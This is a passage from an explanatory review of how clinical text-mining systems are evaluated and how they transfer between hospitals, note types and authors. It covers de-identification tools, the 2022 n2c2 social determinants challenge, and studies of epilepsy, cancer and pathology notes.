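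Heider and Meystre first had to make the categories comparable. The 2006 corpus labels an age as an identifier only if the patient is over 89, as HIPAA does, while the other three label every age. A program that removes all ages would therefore produce false positives on the 2006 corpus but be correct on the others. To address this, they mapped the categories of every corpus and program to a common scheme with three levels of detail. The broadest level separates identifying text from all other text. The middle one has seven groups, such as names and addresses, and the finest separates patients' names from those of staff.

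They also used three rules for deciding whether a program had found an identifier. The table applies them to an invented patient, Ana Torres, whose full name is marked in the reference.

| Text the program marks | Exact | Partial | Fully contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana Torres" | Match | Match | Match |
| "Mrs Ana Torres" | No match | Match | Match |
| "Ana" | No match | Match | No match |

For privacy, the "fully contained" rule is the most sensible because it accepts a program that removes a little too much, but not one that leaves the surname behind. Exact matching penalises the harmless second row, and partial matching gives full credit for the third row.

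No program was best on every corpus and category. Average recall for names was 95.9% for CliniDeID, 88.1% for NLM Scrubber, 84.1% for NeuroNER, 66.9% for MIST and 48.8% for a program called deid. The sixth program, Philter, favoured recall over precision, but it gives names the same label as almost everything else it flags, so its precision on names means little.

The ranking of the systems depends on what an evaluator counts. NLM Scrubber did better than NeuroNER on names, but it doesn't look for telephone numbers or other contact details and is weak on addresses. Across all categories, NeuroNER and CliniDeID had the highest recall. The deid program did much better on names when partial matches counted, because it often found a name but marked only part of it. An evaluator who used only partial matching would have missed this fault. MIST and NeuroNER had lower recall for patients' names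 than for staff names, partly because they labelled some patients as staff. This mistake isn't counted when all names are treated as one category, and it would not expose anyone.

Heider and Meystre both helped write the 2018 paper they cite for CliniDeID, the program that did best on names. They disclose that CliniDeID began as a commercial product and has been free since 2023. They have published their code, so other researchers can check the results on the public corpora, but an evaluation by people with no connection to any of the tools would be more convincing.

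The averages may also overstate how well the programs perform on unfamiliar notes. Heider and Meystre state that no program had trained on the official test notes, but some may have trained on other notes from the same challenges. If so, part of the comparison tested those programs on writing similar to their training notes.

### Recent tests on medical text

Figures from 2025 and 2026 suggest that general-purpose tools still need checking on medical notes. John Snow Labs, which sells de-identification software, cites a 2025 study of 200 neurosurgical documents from the United Kingdom containing 1,449 identifiers. Presidio, a widely used open-source program for finding personal information, had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.51, and missed about 377 identifiers. Philter had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.35. It missed fewer identifiers, about 304, but nearly two thirds of what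 it removed was harmless text. Presidio had the higher F1 (0.60 compared with 0.49) and, by the formula above, the higher F2.

The company also reports a recall of 0.98 for its own product and 0.64 for a model from OpenAI, which found only a quarter of the addresses. A vendor's test of a competitor is weak evidence, particularly if the vendor developed its product on similar notes. However, the company notes that OpenAI warns in its documentation of lower accuracy on medical text and says the model is not an anonymisation tool. These results are for particular products used as supplied, so they don't show what a current large language model could do with a hospital's own instructions and examples.

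### Testing when nobody can share the notes

Researchers can no longer freely repeat the 2016 experiment. Heider and Meystre write that the corpus, once publicly available, is now out of circulation because of privacy concerns. This does not mean that anyone identified a patient. Yogarajan and colleagues describe how the organisers prepared the records, with two annotators working in parallel, a third person settling disagreements, and several rounds of checking and proofreading. If a corpus prepared this carefully still causes concern, a hospital has good reason to hesitate before releasing psychiatric notes that only a program has de-identified.

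The withdrawal also weakens the evidence about new tools. Developers without a copy can't compare their programs with the 2016 scores or run the sight-unseen test again. Anyone who reruns Heider and Meystre's code can use only the 2006 and 2014 corpora, because the South Carolina notes are private too. Both public sets come from Partners HealthCare, and neither is psychiatric. Many developers may also have trained on them, given their age, so a good score may be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar records.

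The NLP Sandbox, a shared evaluation system that Heider and Meystre mention as an alternative, lets a hospital test programs without releasing its notes. Developers submit a program, the hospital runs it on its own records, and the developers receive only the scores. The hospital can therefore test programs on real names and on types of record that it would never release. Developers also can't tune a program to the test notes, because they never see them. But they can't read the program's errors, and the Houston team discovered words like "winterHx" by reading errors. The hospital must also be willing to run outside software on confidential records.

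*Patient Privacy in the Era of Big Data* argues that every institution needs experts to annotate a small random sample of its own records, because otherwise it can't know whether a program's output is really de-identified. The hospital can't also use these records to train the program, and the sample has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If a program finds all 300 patient names in a random sample, its true miss rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, if errors are independent). The 2016 test records had about two patient names each, so a sample of 300 names would require roughly 145 such records.

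## The 2022 challenge on social circumstances and its second-hospital test

The 2016 test of unmodified systems used a new kind of record from a familiar hospital group. In 2022, n2c2 and the University of Washington (UW) added a new hospital by taking systems trained on notes from Boston and testing them on notes from Seattle. The systems had to extract social determinants of health, the living conditions and habits that affect a person's health. The task covered tobacco, alcohol, drugs, employment and living situation, which includes homelessness. A surgeon planning an operation, for example, needs to know whether the patient has somewhere to recover.

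### Why social facts end up in notes

No lab test shows that a patient can't pay the rent. Staff often learn such things in casual conversation, Tanja Magoc, an engineer at the University of Florida, explains in the Journal of AHIMA. For example, a patient mentions missing an appointment for lack of transport, and the nurse writes it down. Diagnosis codes for housing and money problems exist, but until recently staff seldom used them. Many records also have fields for smoking, drinking and drug use, but these often hold only a yes or a no.

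The coded fields still contain a lot that the notes lack. In *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Augment Structured Social Determinants of Health Data*, Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues (2022) ran an extraction system on 430,406 UW notes and compared its output with the coded fields. Of the patients whom either source identified as homeless, 32% appeared only in the notes, 64% only in the coded fields and 4% in both. Among current tobacco users, 19% appeared only in the notes, as did 10% of current drug users. The system probably misidentified some of the patients found only in the notes, and many patients with coded data had no notes for it to search. But even among patients with social history text, 39% of the homeless patients appeared only in the notes and 55% only in the coded fields. A hospital that used just one source would probably miss many homeless patients.

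### How annotators mark an event

The challenge used the Social History Annotation Corpus, described in *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning* (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, 2020). Four medical students annotated the "Social History" sections of notes. They recorded each fact as an event with a trigger (a word or phrase that shows what the event is about) and one or more attributes.

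*Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (Dogan, Yu and Peng, 2026) reproduces a note that includes "EtOH - a glass of wine 1-2x/month". "EtOH", short for ethanol, is the trigger of an alcohol event. The event's status is "current", its amount "a glass", its type "wine" and its frequency "1-2x/month". The patient also lives with her husband and daughter, which gives a living-situation event labeled "with family".

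Status labels come from a fixed list. For tobacco, alcohol and drugs, the options are none, current and past. A living situation also needs one of four types: alone, with family, with others or homeless. Amounts, durations and similar details are recorded only as pieces of the note's text.

The scoring rules, set out by Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner (2023), in *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*, are strict only about those pieces of text:

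- A trigger is correct if it has the right event type and overlaps the reference trigger by at least one character.
- A label such as "current" is correct if it is the right label on a matching trigger, whichever words the system marked for it.
- A piece of text such as an amount must match the reference exactly and belong to a matching trigger.

The wine event has five items to score: the trigger, status, amount, type and frequency. Suppose a system gives the amount as "a glass of wine" and gets the rest right. It has four true positives, one false positive and one false negative, so its F1 is 0.80. A system whose only error is labelling the drinking "past" also scores 0.80, although it has recorded a current drinker as a former one. A system that misses the trigger loses all five items.

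The official score is a micro-average over all items, and items about tobacco, alcohol and drugs make up 71% of the 5,066 in the final Seattle test set, according to counts by Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues. Only about 90 items are "homeless" labels, so a system that assigned the wrong type of living situation in every one of these cases would lose less than two points.

### The three subtasks

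The Boston notes came from MIMIC and were all discharge summaries of intensive care patients, written between 2001 and 2012. The Seattle notes came from the UW and Harborview medical centres between 2008 and 2019, and included emergency, admission and progress notes as well as discharge summaries. The table gives the number of notes in each set and the best F1.

| Subtask | Training notes | Test notes | Best F1 |
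|---|---|---|---|
| A: same source | 1,504 Boston | 373 Boston | 0.901 |
| B: new source | 1,504 Boston | 2,010 Seattle | 0.774 |
| C: new source, with local training | 1,504 Boston and 2,010 Seattle | 518 Seattle | 0.889 |

The organisers ran subtask B before subtask C because the test notes for B became training notes for C. Fifteen teams took part, and Microsoft had the highest score in all three subtasks. Its system used T5, a language model that reads a note and writes out the events in a structured form. Most of the other leading systems used versions of BERT. Dogan and colleagues later tested a prompted language model on the corpus. It scored 0.866, though they accepted overlapping text where the challenge required an exact match.

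### How much of the drop came from the new hospital

Microsoft's score fell by nearly 13 points between subtasks A and B, but the change of hospital explains only part of the drop. The test notes for A were a random sample, but the corpus builders had originally chosen about two thirds of those for B as training notes, using a program that selected varied notes that were hard for it to classify. Such notes mention drug use, unemployment and homelessness more often, and these are harder to extract.

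The organisers also reported separate results for 259 of the subtask B test notes, which were chosen purely at random. On these, the leading teams scored 4 points lower than in subtask A for triggers and 7 points lower for attributes. The comparison is slightly uneven because the top three teams were not all the same in the two subtasks. Still, it suggests that the choice of notes caused around half of the headline drop.

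Scores for living situation fell the most, dropping 14 points for triggers and 17 for labels even on the random sample. Systems transferred well for tobacco, alcohol, drugs and employment. One reason is that homelessness was rare in the Boston notes, accounting for 2% of living situations in the Boston test set and 26% in the Seattle one, according to Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen. The Boston notes also tended to use the word "homeless", while Seattle staff wrote "undomiciled", "living on street" or the name of a shelter, such as "Union Gospel Mission". De-identification would normally remove a shelter's name and with it the evidence that the patient was homeless, so the organisers substituted the names of other shelters in the region.

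Some errors came from the annotation rules. Under the guidelines, "Lives in a private residence" is not an event because it doesn't indicate whether anyone else lives there. Systems trained on Boston notes, where such phrases didn't occur, often labeled it as an event and lost points. Other errors came from the format of the notes. Seattle's templates included blank entries such as "Tobacco use: _", which some systems reported as tobacco use. Systems also missed "nicotine" as a word for tobacco and attributed relatives' jobs to patients.

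Training on Seattle notes brought the scores in subtask C almost back to the level of subtask A. Teams in C had more than twice as many training notes, so some of the gain may have come from the extra notes. But the errors above suggest that much of it came from training on local phrases and templates.

Some facts were still hard to extract even with local training. The system that Lybarger, Dobbins and colleagues trained on both sources had an F1 of at least 0.94 for patients who did not use a substance, but between 0.59 and 0.81 for past use. Its F1 was 0.91 for living with family and 0.80 for homelessness. Notes with several events of the same type were also harder, and these often describe patients with more severe problems. A hospital using such a system to find people who need help would therefore tend to miss those with the greatest need.

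### Whether the ranking held

The table shows the six teams that scored above the average in both of the first two subtasks, with their rank in brackets.

| Team | A: same source | B: new source | C: with local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.901 (1) | 0.774 (1) | 0.889 (1) |
| University of Florida | 0.893 (2) | 0.736 (4) | 0.785 (5) |
| Kaiser Permanente Southern California | 0.884 (3) | 0.768 (2) | Did not enter |
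| Children's Hospital of Philadelphia | 0.879 (4) | 0.766 (3) | 0.881 (2) |
| Philips Research | 0.852 (5) | 0.695 (6) | 0.829 (4) |
| University of Texas at San Antonio | 0.837 (6) | 0.699 (5) | 0.860 (3) |

Microsoft kept first place, but its lead over the second team was never statistically significant. The order of the teams below it changed. Florida's system was significantly better than the Philadelphia hospital's on Boston notes and significantly worse on Seattle notes, so a Seattle hospital that chose between them using the Boston scores would have picked the weaker system.

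Florida's low score in subtask C is harder to explain. Its precision of 0.923 was the highest of the leading teams, but its recall was only 0.683. Teams received the Seattle training notes one day before the test notes and had to submit their output a day after the test notes arrived. The low score may therefore reflect the rush to retrain more than how well the system could learn from local notes.

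### What the design adds and what it leaves out

A challenge with a single source would have produced only the 0.901 score. The 2022 challenge also measured performance at a second hospital and how much local annotation helped. Both sets of notes were annotated under the same guidelines, so the drop can't be due to different definitions of terms such as homelessness. Differing definitions could have affected the comparison of four negation corpora.

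However, the two hospitals' notes also differed in type, year and patients, and the challenge's design doesn't allow these effects to be separated. The challenge also didn't test Seattle-trained systems on Boston notes. Both sources are large American academic centres, and the most recent notes are from 2019. The task covered only sections with a recognisable social history heading, so it provides little evidence about how systems handle a remark in the middle of a progress note. Annotators agreed very closely on triggers (a kappa of 0.94 to 0.97), but the corpus builders measured this on 300 notes, all from Boston.

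Annotators can agree much less when a project asks a broader question. In *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024) had people read the notes of pregnant women for any sign of current or past housing instability, and the readers' kappa was 0.589. Readers often have to infer such instability. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, a study of residential instability in three health systems, gives the example of a patient who "sleeps on her friend's couch". A hospital that wants to find such patients can't assume that a system will do this well because it scored well on the 2022 labels.

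### From Indiana to Florida

Researchers in Indiana wrote rules to detect financial insecurity and housing instability, then ran them at a second institution, University of Florida Health, on more than six million notes. As the Regenstrief Institute's *Natural language processing to extract social risk factors influencing health* (2023) explains, the rules match key phrases, such as a statement that a patient has no permanent address, and use context to distinguish, for instance, a patient who is homeless now from one who was homeless three years ago. After adjustment, accuracy, precision, recall and specificity were all above 0.87 for both problems.

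The researchers adjusted the rules to fit Florida's note templates and the vocabulary of emerging diseases. Magoc told the Journal of AHIMA that the words for social problems were similar in the two regions, but the names of shelters, food pantries and other services differed. Staff can add such names to a list without annotating new notes or retraining a model. Shelter names had caused problems in Seattle too, but the teams in subtask B had no chance to add them.

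The true recall could be far lower than the reported figure if the researchers calculated it directly from the notes they checked. The rules flagged about 19,000 notes for housing instability. People read 10% of these and an equal number of unflagged notes, although unflagged notes were over 300 times as common. Suppose 90% of flagged notes are correct, and one unflagged note in 200 contains a housing problem that the rules missed. A sample of 1,900 notes of each kind would contain 1,710 correct flags and about 10 misses, for a recall of 0.99. All six million notes would contain 17,100 correct flags and about 30,000 misses, for a recall of 0.36. Precision doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the flagged notes.

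Adjusting a system locally doesn't guarantee a good result. The study of three health systems also modified its rules for each site, yet precision ranged from 0.45 to 1.0 and recall from 0.68 to 0.96.

A later test at University of Florida Health used a different system, SODA, and a much harder standard. In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared SODA's output with 414 patients' answers to a confidential survey. SODA had scored above 0.90 on annotated notes. But in eight of the nine areas surveyed, it found at most about 16% of the patients who reported a problem, and it found none of the 22 with unstable housing. Extraction was probably not the main cause, since the researchers reviewed 60 of the misses and attributed only four clearly to SODA. In other cases, the patient had given staff a different answer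 or had been asked a different question in the survey. The survey is also an imperfect standard, since it agreed poorly with the hospital's own questionnaire. But an annotated corpus can only test whether a system finds what staff wrote, and patients may never have told staff about their problems.

### Pretraining at one hospital and training at another

Bear Don't Walk, Sun and colleagues studied pretraining, the stage in which a model such as BERT learns from unannotated text, in *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need* (2021). They pretrained three versions of one model, each on about 255 million tokens of notes. The first version used intensive care notes from Boston, the second used intensive care notes from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, and the third used general notes from Columbia.

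They then trained every version on annotated notes from each institution and tested it on other notes from the same place. The tasks were to assign diagnosis codes and to classify social facts such as smoking and housing. The three versions did not differ significantly on either task. The evidence is fairly strong for diagnosis codes, with 12,000 test notes at Columbia alone. It is weak for social facts in Boston, where a test with only 91 training notes and 56 test notes could easily miss a real difference.

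These results are compatible with the drop in subtask B, because the local work differed.

| Test | Brought from elsewhere | Local work before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtask B | System trained on annotated Boston notes | None | F1 of 0.774 |
| Subtask C | Annotated Boston notes | Training on 2,010 annotated Seattle notes | F1 of 0.889 |
| Indiana to Florida | Rules based on key phrases | Changes for templates, new terms and local names | Above 0.87 on every measure |
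| Pretraining study | Model pretrained on unannotated notes | Training on annotated local notes | No significant difference |

Only subtask B tested a system with no local adjustment. The pretraining study is closer to subtask C, and Bear Don't Walk and colleagues write that a model trained for a particular task probably still needs adapting to a new institution. So a hospital can reasonably start with a language model pretrained elsewhere. But if a vendor quotes a good score from a second hospital, the buyer should ask what the developers changed there before testing, and who would make similar changes for the buyer's own templates and shelter names.

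## Epilepsy and cancer notes from different authors and hospitals

The 2022 challenge used one set of guidelines, but the notes from its two hospitals differed in several ways at once. Other studies also kept their guidelines fixed but changed less about the notes, so they give a better idea of how much accuracy a system loses because someone else wrote the text.

### Seizure notes by specialists and other doctors

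Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built a system to track how patients with epilepsy fare over time. It uses models similar to BERT to classify each note as showing that the patient is free of seizures, showing that the patient is still having them, or giving too little information to tell. It also extracts the text that describes how often the seizures occur and the text that dates the most recent one.

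The researchers trained the system on 700 notes by epileptologists, neurologists who specialise in epilepsy, and tested it on another 300. They then ran it, without further training, on 100 notes by other neurologists at the same institution and 100 by staff outside neurology. All 200 notes contained the word "seizure", and the annotators followed the original rules. Finally, the researchers tested the system on 100 notes by epileptologists at the University of Michigan.

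The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs from the score for Pennsylvania's epileptologists. For seizure freedom, the score is the share of notes classified correctly. For the other two facts, the Pennsylvania score is an F1 based on overlapping text, and the Michigan score is the share of correct answers.

| Authors of the test notes | Seizure freedom | Seizure frequency | Date of last seizure |
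|---|---|---|---|
| Other neurologists, Pennsylvania | −0.17 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Staff outside neurology, Pennsylvania | −0.29 | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Epilepsy specialists, Michigan | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The system performed better on notes by specialists at another hospital than on notes by non-specialists at its own. For seizure freedom, its scores on the Michigan notes and on those from outside neurology differ by 0.17, which is unlikely to be due to chance even with only 100 notes in each set. The difference between its scores on notes from Michigan and from Pennsylvania's other neurologists is only 0.05 and could easily be due to chance.

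People found the neurologists' notes no harder than the epileptologists'. Two annotators judging seizure freedom reached a kappa of 0.82 on both, and 0.74 on notes from outside neurology. Most of the information was therefore there for a reader to find, and the system's trouble came from how it was written.

The rise in the score for seizure frequency is misleading. Epileptologists stated a frequency in 36% of their notes, other neurologists in 14% and staff outside neurology in 7%. The system recognised notes with no stated frequency equally well whoever wrote them, but when a frequency was stated, its answers matched the reference less well for non-specialists' notes. Suppose it scores 0.95 on notes with no frequency, and on notes with one it scores 0.70 for epileptologists and 0.50 for staff outside neurology. Its overall score would rise from 0.86 for epileptologists' notes to 0.92 for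 those by staff outside neurology, even though it was worse at extracting the frequencies they stated. A hospital should ask for separate scores for notes that contain the fact and notes that don't.

The Michigan results for frequency and dates may slightly overstate the system's accuracy. Those notes had no reference annotations, so one of the researchers read the system's output and judged whether it was right. A reviewer who sees a plausible answer may accept it even if an independent annotator would not have written it. The researchers also ran the system once on these notes, rather than five times as they did in Pennsylvania.

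Some weaknesses would affect the system at any hospital. Copied text can leave a note with an old statement about seizures that contradicts the new one. The system also gives only one answer of each kind per note, so it can't record both frequencies for a patient who has brief lapses of awareness every week and a convulsion once a year, though a doctor would treat the two very differently.

### Medical specialties in one intensive care database

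Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, looked for similar losses within a single hospital's intensive care units. They took 2,955 sentences from MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston database, each naming a cancer, heart or lung condition. (Some of the "cancer" conditions, such as cysts, were benign.) Two team members divided the sentences between them and labelled each one "yes", "no" or "maybe", according to whether the patient had the condition. The team trained SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, on each specialty and on combinations of them.

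They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate as the threshold for saying "yes" moves from strict to lenient. The area under it has a simple meaning. If you pick one positive and one negative case at random, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives the positive case the higher score, with ties counting as half:

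AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.1. The positive case has the higher score in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't change just because positive cases are rarer in one set of notes than in another.

Models trained on one specialty had a mean AUC of 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that mixed or partly overlapped with it, and 0.83 on other specialties. The results behind these averages were very uneven. The table averages the results over the three labels.

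| Training sentences | Tested on cancer | Tested on heart | Tested on lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Heart | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lung | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Nearly all of the loss occurred when models trained on heart or lung sentences were tested on cancer sentences. The loss between the other sets was small, and the cancer model did slightly better on heart sentences than the heart model did.

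The likely cause is the type of note. Every cancer sentence in the test set came from a discharge summary, a limitation that Khambete and colleagues acknowledge. Only 3% of the heart sentences and 4% of the lung sentences did, and most of the others came from nursing notes and radiology reports. The heart and lung models were therefore trained on hardly any discharge summaries. The cancer training sentences were more varied, with just over half from discharge summaries, which may explain why the cancer model transferred so well. The study is therefore stronger evidence for an effect of note type than for an effect of medical specialty.

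Torii and colleagues' work with the 2010 notes left open whether a second source helps by adding variety or just by adding data. Khambete and colleagues also answered this question, by keeping the amount of data nearly constant. Their model for all three specialties trained on 688 sentences, compared with 631 to 783 for the single-specialty models. It still came close to or beat the best single-specialty model on every test, so variety helped even without extra data.

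AUC can understate how much a model's performance drops in use. When the cancer model looked for "no" sentences, its AUC fell from 0.99 on cancer sentences to 0.87 on heart sentences. But with the threshold set to find 90% of the "no" sentences, its precision fell from 0.94 to 0.22. At that precision, most of the conditions it marked as ruled out would be ones the patient had or might have. The heart model's precision was even lower on its own specialty, at 0.09, so the heart test set may have been difficult. Either way, a hospital needs to know the precision and recall at the threshold it will use.

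### Breast cancer notes in Minnesota and at Mayo Clinic

The two previous studies found large performance losses within single hospitals. *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* (2023) describes a test across two hospitals in the same state. Annotators followed one guideline to mark cancer details, such as tumour size and stage, in 200 documents from the University of Minnesota and 161 from Mayo Clinic. The researchers compared three models: a conditional random field, an older type of neural network that reads text in both directions, and CancerBERT (a version of BERT adapted to cancer notes).

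CancerBERT did best at both hospitals. A version developed at one hospital and then trained further on notes from the other had an F1 of 0.925, compared with 0.932 for a version trained only on the second hospital's notes. A hospital that already had this many annotated notes therefore gained no accuracy by starting from another hospital's model. Doing so would make more sense for a hospital with only a few dozen annotated notes.

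The researchers also calculated an entity coverage score, which measures how far the phrases in a test set had appeared in the training notes with the same label. A phrase that never appeared in training scores 0, and one that always had the same label scores 1. If the training notes labeled "II" as a stage three times and as a grade once, "II" as a stage in the test notes would score 0.75. A low score means the model must rely on context, because the phrases were either missing from the training notes or had conflicting labels there.

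This score would be useful if it could predict a loss between hospitals, but the study did not test that directly. The researchers calculated coverage on Minnesota's own test set. For the loss between hospitals, they instead measured how similar the two hospitals' phrases were, and found that this similarity correlated with the loss. The marked phrases were also more alike across the hospitals than the notes as a whole. That is reasonable for cancer, since doctors everywhere use much the same terms for a tumour's stage and type, while the text around those terms follows local habits.

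### Pathology reports from seven hospitals

Text-mining systems seem to transfer between hospitals better on pathology reports than on most notes. *Do Neural Information Extraction Algorithms Generalize Across Institutions?* (Santus, Li and colleagues, 2019) used 24,881 breast pathology reports from seven hospitals, each annotated by hand for nine attributes describing types of cancer and atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer). The team trained a neural network on reports from one, two or four hospitals and tested it at five organisations, some of which had supplied no training reports.

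| Hospitals in the training data | Accuracy across institutions |
|---|---|
| One | 93.9% |
| Two | 95.7% |
| Four | 96.0% |

Training on reports from more hospitals improved accuracy only at hospitals outside the training data. The error rate there fell from 6.1% with one training hospital to 4.3% with two and 4.0% with four. Taggers trained on the 2010 notes also gained most from a second source.

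These percentages are not comparable with the F1 scores of other studies, because accuracy counts true negatives, which F1 ignores. If one type of atypia appears in 5% of reports, a program that never finds it is 95% accurate. If errors are independent, a system that is 93.9% accurate on each of nine attributes gets all nine right in 57% of reports, compared with 69% at 96% accuracy. The actual percentages are probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in the same reports.

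Still, the loss at unfamiliar hospitals was small, as might be expected. Pathologists describe specimens in shared diagnostic terms, and their reports rarely mention the patient's family, job or other illnesses. The task was also easier because the system only had to decide whether a report described each attribute, not find where a phrase began or ended. However, breast pathology has more than 50 possible diagnoses and pathologists word them in many ways, so the system could do much worse than its average on reports of rare conditions from unfamiliar hospitals.

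A single narrative note may describe the course of an illness, list drugs, repeat last month's examination and record what a relative said on the telephone. Each part follows the habits of a particular doctor or department. So a hospital shouldn't take good results on pathology reports as evidence of how well text mining will work on its progress notes, even if the same vendor supplies both tools.

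### Adding notes annotated under other rules

If notes from a second hospital help, any available annotated corpus might help too. Three of the researchers from the 2010 experiments tested this in *Pooling annotated corpora for clinical concept extraction* (Wagholikar, Torii and colleagues, 2013). They trained their software to find medical problems using the 349 training notes from i2b2 combined with 160 notes from Mayo Clinic. This time the two sets of notes had been annotated under different guidelines, as in the comparison of negation corpora.

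| Training notes | Exact F1 on Mayo notes | Exact F1 on i2b2 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus as the test notes | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| The other corpus | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.75 |

Pooling all the notes lowered F1 by 12 points on the Mayo notes and by 4 points on the i2b2 notes. The Mayo score probably fell further because the i2b2 corpus has nearly six times as many marked problems, so its annotation conventions outweighed Mayo's.

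Some of those conventions are clinically trivial. About 11% of the problems marked in the i2b2 notes begin with an article, as in "the cough", and another 3% begin with "his" or "her". The Mayo annotators left such words out. When the researchers automatically removed them from the i2b2 annotations, the loss from pooling on the Mayo notes shrank from 12 points to 6. With relaxed scoring, the loss was only 3 points to begin with and fell to 2.

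Other differences were harder to repair than an extra "the", which a program can strip from a phrase. The i2b2 guidelines counted viruses and bacteria as problems and the Mayo guidelines did not, while the Mayo guidelines included injuries and poisoning. Mayo annotators also marked "cancer" in the name of a cancer department, which doesn't indicate whether the patient has cancer. Only a person can go back and mark the injuries that earlier guidelines didn't call for.

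Pooling did help when the researchers used only a small part of the Mayo corpus. With few local notes, the software missed many problems, and it learned more phrases from the i2b2 notes. Pooling nearly always raised recall and always lowered precision. As the number of local notes grew, the gain in recall shrank until it no longer made up for the lost precision. Wagholikar and colleagues conclude that notes from elsewhere are worth adding only while the local corpus is below some critical size, though they caution that their evidence comes from one pair of corpora. The two corpora also differed in their types of note, but the researchers could not examine this difference because neither corpus recorded the types.

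Adding i2b2 notes to the training data has sometimes worked. *A Study of Concept Extraction Across Different Types of Clinical Notes* (2015) describes three new sets of notes, from cardiology, neurology and orthopaedics. Performance differed substantially between the sets, but training on i2b2 and specialty notes together gave the best results for all three. The most effective approach trained some classifiers on i2b2 notes and others on specialty notes, then learned how to weight their predictions, so no single model had to fit both sources at once.

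A hospital in another country may lose much more accuracy by relying only on notes from elsewhere. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, trained four medical language models on the reduced i2b2 corpus and tested them on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The models' F1 scores were 0.84 to 0.87 on the i2b2 test notes but 0.58 to 0.71 on the Pakistani ones. Training instead on no more than 160 local notes gave scores of 0.78 to 0.83 on the Pakistani notes. The locally trained models did even worse on the i2b2 notes, at 0.42 to 0.62, so neither set of notes was enough to train a model for both settings.

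Six clinicians in Pakistan labelled the local notes, using the same three concept types as i2b2. They may have drawn the boundaries of a problem or treatment differently, as the Mayo annotators did, so the fall of 15 to 26 points probably isn't all due to differences in how the notes were written. The fall would have looked much smaller if measured by accuracy, since the model that did worst on the Pakistani notes, with an F1 of 0.58, still labelled 89% of the tokens correctly.

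### What changes when the author changes

Vocabulary is the most obvious difference between two sets of notes, but the text around a fact can matter just as much. The Pennsylvania researchers compared each test note with the training notes by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other and by using a neural network to estimate how close they were in meaning. They did this separately for the sentences that contained the answer and for the surrounding text.

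The system generally did better on notes that resembled its training notes. Similarity in the answer mattered most when the system had to find a phrase, while similarity in the surrounding text mattered more when it had to judge whether the patient was free of seizures. The surrounding text also changed most consistently in meaning from epileptologists to other neurologists to staff outside neurology. An epileptologist's whole note is about epilepsy, whereas a cardiologist may mention a seizure in one line of a note about the heart. A list of synonyms for "seizure" would do little to help the system handle these differences in surrounding text.

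The mix of patients varies with who wrote the notes. In the epileptologists' notes, 62% of patients were still having seizures, compared with 47% in the other neurologists' notes and 35% in those from outside neurology. Across the same three groups, the share of notes with too little information to tell rose from 8% to 20% to 35%. The accuracy of a program that always answered "still having seizures" would therefore fall by 27 percentage points between the first group and the last. The real system read the text, but if it had learned to give that answer whenever a note was vague, it would also have made more mistakes on the non-specialists' notes.

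The system had trouble finding the right passage in some Michigan notes. It reads only about 1,500 characters of each note, and in Pennsylvania it chose them by searching for headings such as "Interval History". Some Michigan notes had no such headings, so the researchers added other search phrases and used the beginning of the note if none appeared. Only 85% of the selected passages contained all the correct information, and the information missing from the other 15% could account for some or even all of the 0.12 lost on seizure freedom. Better rules for finding the passage might have recovered much of the loss without retraining.

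Templates create a different kind of ambiguity. *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information*, a study of notes on inflammatory bowel disease, identifies unticked checklist boxes as a particular difficulty. An unticked box next to "diarrhoea" could mean that the patient doesn't have it or that nobody asked. The annotators judged 61% of signs and symptoms to be negated, but only 1% of diagnoses. A system trained on diagnoses in ordinary prose would be poorly prepared for a page of mostly absent symptoms.

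A hospital can look for some of these differences before it annotates anything. Khambete and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between each pair of training and test sets, which requires no labels. Models did worse on more distant sentences, and distance accounted for 35% of the variation in AUC for "yes" and 30% for "no". It accounted for almost none of the variation for "maybe", so it would not help predict how well a model handles suspected diagnoses. The 49 comparisons also reused the same few sets of sentences, which makes the relationship look more certain than it is. A distance score could help a hospital decide which departments' notes to annotate first, but it leaves too much of the variation in performance unexplained to replace annotation.

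## Large language models tested on clinical notes

Most of the systems in these transfer tests were trained on a few hundred annotated notes, so unfamiliar wording easily caused errors. Large language models are trained on far more text, and researchers have tested whether this makes them more reliable on notes from elsewhere. The results depend heavily on how the researchers used the models and scored the output.

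### Tagging, fine-tuning and prompting

Like many of the 2010 concept systems, a fine-tuned tagger such as BERT labels every token in a note, so its output always has exact positions. Training on annotated notes also teaches it the corpus's conventions, such as whether to include "her" in "her diabetes".

Generative models, such as those in the GPT, Claude and LLaMA families, write new text. Developers can fine-tune them on annotated notes so that they learn the annotators' conventions. For example, Hu and colleagues trained LLaMA models to copy out each sentence with tags around the concepts. Alternatively, developers can prompt an unchanged model with written instructions and perhaps a few examples. Prompting takes little or no annotation, but the model gets no information about conventions that the prompt doesn't explain.

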